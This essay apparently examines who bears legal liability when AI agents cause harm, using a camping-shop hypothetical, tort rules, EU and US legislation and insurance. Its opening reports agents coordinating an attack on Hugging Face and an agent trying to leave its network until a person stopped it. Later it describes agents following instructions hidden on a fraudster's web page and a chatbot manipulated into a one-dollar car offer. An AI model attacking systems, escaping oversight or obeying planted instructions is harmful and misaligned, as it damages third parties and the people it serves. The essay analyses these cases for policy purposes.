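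Many uneventful runs are also weaker evidence of safety than they seem, because agents built on the same model share its faults. The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face did not fail independently. They passed discoveries to one another, and most agents that came across the exchange during the attack joined in.

Near misses are more useful than totals if someone investigates them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more cases of misbehaviour across the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such cases systematically and independent researchers to examine the worst. An investigation can establish what stopped the agent. In AISI's most serious case, a person stopped it by reading the code carefully and refusing. That is much less reassuring than if the agent had been unable to leave its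 network.

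## Who answers when an agent causes harm?

Investigators may establish what an agent did, but a court still has to decide who pays for the damage. The law normally places responsibility on people who knew about a danger and could control it. When an agent acts, the developer, the deployer and the user each have some of the knowledge and control, so each can plausibly blame another. Legal scholars call this the accountability gap. Fraser and Suzor, whom Reed and colleagues cite, argue that holding someone accountable makes sense only if the same party had both knowledge and control.

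### Two mistakes by a shop's agent

Suppose a small camping shop uses an agent to write its product pages and order stock. The agent runs on a large developer's model, and a software firm, the deployer, has adapted it for shops. The agent describes a gas stove as safe to use inside a tent, and a customer who uses it there suffers carbon monoxide poisoning. The agent also pays $30,000 in advance for sleeping bags to a fraudster whose website contains hidden instructions for AI agents. The fraudster is most to blame for the lost money, but nobody can find him.

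| | What it knew | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer** | Its model sometimes invents facts and obeys text hidden in web pages. It had never heard of the shop. | Trained the model to resist hidden instructions, and told deployers how often it fails |
| **Deployer** | The agent would write safety claims and pay suppliers. | Made the agent copy safety information from manufacturers, and blocked payments to unapproved suppliers |
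| **Shop** | Gas stoves are dangerous in tents. It had never dealt with this supplier. | Read the page before publishing it, and telephoned the supplier |

The shop could have prevented both losses with a few minutes' work, but it bought the agent to avoid that work. It may also not have known that a website could give its agent instructions. Reed and colleagues explain that a user may be unaware of a risk because firms further up the supply chain keep it confidential, because those firms don't know of it either, or because it arises only when their products are combined. They would hold a regulated firm primarily responsible for its agent and give the other firms shares of responsibility based on what each contributed, knew and could have prevented. That seems fair, but a court would have to turn those shares into percentages, and the table shows how much the parties could dispute them.

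### Agents without intentions

Many legal rules depend on what a person intended, and an agent has no intentions in the human sense. If courts applied these rules literally, a company could escape some kinds of liability by replacing its staff with software. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, propose two approaches that the law already uses for people and companies. Courts can presume that an agent intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, or they can ignore intention and ask whether the people who designed and used the agent took reasonable care. Under either approach, a person or company is liable, and using an agent in place of an employee doesn't lower anyone's duty of care.

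Ayres and Balkin also explain why courts sometimes do consider what a person actually believed. If people could be punished for honest mistakes in what they say, many would keep quiet, and the public would lose valuable speech. This reason doesn't apply to a program, which has no freedom of speech to protect and no fear of punishment. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) goes further and proposes letting courts treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes, without making the system a legal person.

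A Canadian tribunal has already refused to let a company avoid responsibility by blaming its software. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline refused to pay because its rules required him to ask before travelling. In *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Haykel (2025) describes how the tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether or not a chatbot wrote it. The camping shop probably couldn't avoid responsibility by blaming its software either.

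### The poisoned customer

In a negligence claim, the customer must show that someone failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the injury. The claim against the shop is strong, because anyone who sells gas stoves should know not to recommend them for use in tents. The claim against the developer is harder to prove. The developer could argue that it could not have foreseen this mistake, and courts have no accepted standard of care for building agents.

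Ayres and Balkin propose that courts compare the developer to the maker of a badly designed product. Courts would ask whether a safer design would have reduced the risk enough to justify its cost. A general warning that the model makes mistakes would not excuse a careless design.

The customer may also be partly at fault, for example if she ignored a warning printed on the stove. American states treat shared fault very differently. Suppose her injury cost $80,000. The table uses Haykel's count of state rules, which leaves out South Dakota because its rule is unique.

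| Rule | Where it applies | Award if she is 50% at fault | Award if she is 60% at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Any fault bars the claim** | 4 states and Washington, D.C. | $0 | $0 |
| **Award falls in proportion to fault** | 12 states | $40,000 | $32,000 |
| **Fault of 50% or more bars the claim** | 10 states | $0 | $0 |
| **Fault of 51% or more bars the claim** | 23 states | $40,000 | $0 |

Haykel worries that developers will often be able to argue that the user was at least half to blame. In most states that argument can reduce the award to nothing, and it will be easier to make about agents because users give them instructions and passwords.

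Under strict liability, the customer would have to prove only that the agent caused the injury, not that anyone was careless. The law already treats employers this way when an employee wrongs someone in the course of the job, however carefully the employer chose and trained that employee. Strict liability gives a firm a reason to take precautions that no court would have thought to demand, and to stop using an agent that remains dangerous despite them. But a shop that did everything right would still have to pay damages.

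Manufacturers of defective products often face strict liability too, but American courts have usually treated software as a service, not a product. Haykel thinks this made more sense for passive software tools than for agents, which act and can do direct harm. Maarten Herbosch, a legal scholar at KU Leuven, would fit agents into existing product law by treating flawed training data as a manufacturing defect, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He favors refining the law of negligence and defective products to deal with AI over creating a new body of law.

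### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were not careless. EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* reproduces the passage on software, which includes software that customers use over the internet. The directive covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*. Older products stay under the old rules, but Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that a substantial modification or update may bring one under the new rules. Because firms update agents often, many older ones could soon be covered.

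If the camping shop were in Germany, the customer could claim against the deployer that put the agent on the market, and perhaps against the developer as the maker of a component. A court can presume that a product was defective if the manufacturer refuses to disclose relevant evidence, or if a defect is at least likely but the technology is so complex that proving it would be excessively difficult.

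Her main obstacle is that the directive does not count information as a product. The deployer could argue that a false sentence injured her and the software that wrote it worked normally. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, under the old directive, that a newspaper containing harmful health advice was not a defective product. She could reply that a newspaper only carries the advice, whereas software that invents safety claims is itself unsafe. Her argument seems stronger, but a court might not accept it.

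The directive would not help the shop recover its $30,000. It entitles people, not companies, to compensation, and it does not cover purely financial losses. The shop would have to rely on its contracts or national law, both of which the directive leaves in place.

### Who bears the loss of $30,000?

If a human purchasing clerk orders goods within her authority, agency law binds her employer to the deal. An AI agent cannot legally be an agent because it is not a person, but the result under contract law is much the same. A Connecticut statute that Ayres and Balkin cite lets electronic agents form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents had agreed to. A United Nations model law makes the user of an automated system responsible for its transactions unless the other party knew, or should have realised, that the system was acting in a way the user did not intend.

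If the shop wanted 40 sleeping bags and its agent ordered 400 from an honest supplier, the shop would therefore probably have to pay for 400. An order for 400,000 should make any supplier suspicious. In 2023, users manipulated a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot into offering a car worth about $70,000 for one dollar, a price that should likewise make any buyer suspicious.

The shop can cancel its contract with the fraudster, but that won't help if he has disappeared. It can try to recover the money from the deployer or the developer, but their contracts usually favour the seller. The think tank CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) quotes OpenAI's standard business terms, which limit its total liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. If the deployer used the same terms and the shop paid $50 a month, the shop could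 recover at most $600. A negligence claim might not recover more, because courts are often reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses that the parties could have dealt with in their contract. The shop would probably bear almost the whole loss.

The result would be different if the deployer had secretly set the agent to prefer suppliers that paid the deployer a commission. A human buyer who secretly favored suppliers in return for commissions would break her duty of loyalty to the shop. The law professor Christina Lee calls developers with this kind of hidden influence "shadow principals", according to The Regulatory Review. Agency law has no category for them, so she would extend the duty of loyalty to cover them.

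Rossini's *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (2026) finds that the gaps in liability are widest for model developers, which fits the shop's case. Weil's *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026) proposes changing the law to make AI companies liable for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. According to Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, the AI LEAD Act, a bill in Congress, would strike out contract terms that unreasonably limit a developer's liability to deployers.

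By contrast, AEI's *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes* argues that courts should apply the same law whether a human or a machine causes the harm, and that special rules for AI would reduce its benefits. That is a good argument against punishing the use of AI as such. But applying ordinary contract law to the shop leaves the loss with the party that knew least about hidden instructions.

### Approval before and lawsuits after

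Lawsuits have a great advantage over rules set in advance because nobody has to know beforehand which precaution would work, whereas a regulator might require the wrong one. A deployer that expects to pay for its agent's mistakes has a reason to find the cheapest way to prevent them, whether that is a better model, a list of approved suppliers or a phone call.

This incentive disappears if nobody can trace the cause. Without a log, the customer may not be able to show whether the false claim about the stove came from the model, the deployer's instructions or an error in the shop's catalogue. The incentive also weakens when losses are small and spread across many customers. If the agent exaggerates how warm a sleeping bag is and 2,000 customers each pay $15 too much, none of them will sue.

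A firm's incentive to prevent harm is also too weak if the harm could exceed everything it owns. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a flaw in the agent will let fraudsters take $30,000 from each of 100 shops. The expected loss is $300,000, and fixing the flaw would cost $100,000, so the deployer should fix it. But if the deployer owns only $500,000, it can expect to lose at most 10 per cent of that, or $50,000, so it saves money by leaving the flaw alone.

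Rules set in advance can deal with some of these problems. They can require a log and name the person responsible before anything goes wrong, as British rules do for senior managers in finance. The EU's AI Act requires logs only for high-risk uses, so it would not require one in the poisoned customer's case. A regulator can also act for 2,000 customers who would never sue.

The danger is that deployers will use approval as a defence. A deployer whose agent passed an official test can tell the court that the government thought it safe enough, even if the test never covered stoves or fraudulent websites. Rogers found that American medical devices appear to have become safer after their makers lost a legal defence that came with official clearance. A law can prevent this problem by treating approval as evidence of care that the victim may rebut.

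Haykel suggests a presumption in the opposite direction. If a victim showed that an agent departed from published reliability methods or the industry's best practices, the court would presume the developer liable unless the developer proved that it had met the standards or taken reasonable precautions. He justifies this partly by the economic principle that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, which he thinks is often the developer. That is convincing for hidden instructions, which thousands of shops cannot each learn to detect, but less so for the stove, because the shop only had to read its own page.

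### Lawsuits, immunity or a compensation fund

Haykel compares three policies for dealing with harm from agents, which he calls the stick, the carrot and the net. The stick is ordinary liability, made easier to use by legal presumptions and by greater transparency about how developers work.

Some bills would encourage firms to adopt safeguards by offering them protection from lawsuits. A California bill, SB 813, would let the state's attorney general authorise private organisations to audit and certify developers. Certified developers would gain a defence against claims for injury or property damage. The federal RISE Act would protect developers from claims over errors their systems make when used by professionals such as doctors and lawyers, as long as the developers publish detailed documentation. The professionals would remain fully liable.

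Immunity might persuade companies to agree to inspections. But Haykel points out that private auditors would need customers and could compete by being lenient. He adds that an audit may be out of date within weeks, and that the riskiest developers could decline to take part. He suggests smaller rewards, such as a cap on damages, or immunity only from claims by those who chose to use the agent. Under the second, the camping shop could not sue a certified developer, but its poisoned customer could. This seems the best of his variants because she never agreed to the risk.

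A no-fault fund could compensate people harmed by AI agents without establishing who was at fault. The United States has one for vaccine injuries, which has paid over $4 billion since the 1980s. A victim would need to show only that they were harmed in a way the fund covers, and could be paid long before a court worked out what each firm knew. But nobody has the data to determine how much each firm should contribute. If joining were voluntary, the safest firms might stay out to avoid paying for harm caused by others. Firms in the fund would also have less reason to be careful.

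For the last problem, Haykel proposes a fund like the one America uses for oil spills, which pays victims when the polluter cannot or will not, then tries to recover the money from the polluter. He would start with a narrow trial for agents, covering, for example, unauthorised payments above a minimum amount. Such a fund would suit the shop's case well because it would have the time, money and expertise to pursue a developer, which the shop and its customer lack.

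### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act on 21 July 2026, the day OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the bill covers agents that consumers use for online shopping and similar tasks. Large platforms would have to give these agents access on the same terms as their users. In return, the agents' providers would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission, which could remove them for breaking the rules.

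The agents would owe their users duties like a trustee's. An earlier draft, the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act of 2026* (2026), required an agent to follow the user's directions and reasonable expectations, avoid foreseeable harm, act with the care of "an ordinarily prudent person", and keep real-time records that the user can see. No contract could waive these duties. An agent could hand its authority to another company's agent only with the user's specific permission, and the second agent would owe the same duties.

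A provider certified by an approved private body would be presumed to have complied, but the FTC could rebut that presumption. The draft also barred any certifier that gets most of its revenue from a single provider or platform. This is a sensible protection against lenient auditors, although even a certifier with ten customers has a reason to be lenient if it wants to keep them all.

The bill's largest omission is compensation. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill does not settle when an agent can legally bind its user, or who bears the loss when an agent acts without permission. If someone's shopping agent books a hotel that costs three times what they expected, the records would show what happened and the FTC might fine the provider, but the bill does not determine who pays for the room. It would do even less for the camping shop, because the fraudster's website is not a large platform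 and the agent that described the stove was working for the seller. The bill is still in committee and will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

### When a weak duty makes a product less safe

To protect the shop's customers, legislators could require the deployer to meet a minimum safety standard. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses a mathematical model to show that such a rule can make the product less safe if the standard is low and the developer has no duty of its own.

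In the simplest version, the developer first brings the technology to a safety level *d*, and the deployer then raises it to a final level *s*. Safer products earn more, and the two firms share the revenue. Suppose each firm receives revenue of *s*, the developer's work costs *d*², and the deployer's work costs (*s* − *d*)². These amounts are invented, and in the full model the firms also bargain over how to divide the revenue.

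Without regulation, each firm adds safety until one more unit would cost more than it earns. Each stops at 0.5, so the product reaches a safety level of 1. Suppose the law requires the deployer to bring the product up to 0.8. The developer can then add nothing, knowing that the deployer must still reach 0.8. The developer's profit rises from 0.75 to 0.8 because it no longer spends money on safety. The deployer would prefer a safer starting point, but it still makes a small profit and stays in business.

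| Rule | Safety added by developer | Final safety | Developer's profit | Deployer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| **Deployer must reach 0.8** | 0 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| **Developer must reach 0.6 and deployer 1.2** | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

The last row shows the model's more hopeful result, in which a duty on both firms leaves both earning more. Each firm pays for all of its own safety work but receives only half of the revenue that work produces, so without regulation both do too little. The duty commits each to doing more. A strict enough duty on the deployer alone could also make the product safer, but the developer would then leave most of the work to the deployer.

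Laufer and colleagues show that backfiring occurs under a wide range of conditions, provided that without the rule the developer would have invested something in safety and the deployer would have made a profit. They assume that customers pay more for safety and that a regulator can measure it as a single number. But customers may not notice whether an agent can resist hidden instructions. If they don't, the developer has less reason to invest even without a rule, so there is less investment for a weak rule to discourage. Even so, the model is a good reason not to put every duty on the deployer just because the deployer is closest to the harm.

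### Why insurers do not yet enforce standards

Insurance could solve several of these problems. If deployers had to carry liability insurance, victims could be paid even if the deployer went bankrupt. Insurers would also have a reason to ask about approved suppliers and payment limits before offering a policy, and to charge careless firms more. CSIS describes how American fire insurers founded the body that writes fire safety codes, and how car insurers paid for the crash tests that have influenced vehicle design for decades.

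Many insurers are preparing to exclude AI from their liability policies. A standard clause that excludes generative AI from general business liability policies became available on 1 January 2026. More than 60 insurers applied for AI exclusions during the year, and CSIS cites a report that state regulators had approved over 80 per cent of such requests. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a policyholder would lose cover for a claim even if the plaintiff only alleged that AI was involved. Some insurers may never use these clauses, and AIG has said it has no current plans to.

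For now, the camping shop's ordinary policy might cover the customer's injury. Covering the $30,000 would probably require a separate crime policy, which most businesses do not have.

Insurers have three main difficulties. First, they lack data on losses. Claims over false AI output have ranged from 812 Canadian dollars in the Air Canada case to $110 million in a defamation claim against Google, so an average is of little use. Second, insurers cannot see which models a company uses or whether its safeguards exist, and the companies with the riskiest agents are the most eager to buy cover. Third, thousands of customers may depend on the same model. Ordinary insurance works because few customers have losses at the same time, but a single flaw in a model could cause losses at every business that uses it.

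Developers can't buy enough insurance. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million in coverage for AI risks but faces claims for billions. A few specialist insurers cover AI after asking about safeguards, but their policies max out at $25 million to $50 million.

CSIS proposes four remedies:

1. The federal government would build a database of AI incidents, modelled on the one to which pilots and air traffic controllers report near misses.
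2. State insurance regulators would set up a working group with federal officials before the exclusions become standard.
3. Congress would prepare a federal guarantee for catastrophic losses that hit many companies together, like the one it created for nuclear power in 1957.
4. Governments would license independent organisations to check companies' safeguards against common standards.

The database should come first, as CSIS argues, because it is the cheapest and insurers cannot set prices without it. The independent checkers would be as tempted to be lenient as the auditors in California's bill, but insurers would have a reason to choose strict ones, because they would lose their own money by trusting a lenient checker. The federal guarantee is the riskiest proposal, because companies protected from their largest losses may take less care to avoid them.

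CSIS goes too far in suggesting that, for many businesses, an uninsurable activity is effectively prohibited. A large company may refuse to buy from an uninsured supplier, but a small shop that loses its insurance may keep using the agent, which leaves its customers less protected than before.

Insurers also have no reason to demand care from a firm that would never have to pay for harm. The Institute for Law & AI warns that insurance will stop reflecting the real risk if immunity, federal limits on state law or weak enforcement reduce what firms owe. If a contract caps the developer's liability at $600, the developer's insurer has little reason to check whether the model follows instructions hidden on a fraudster's website.
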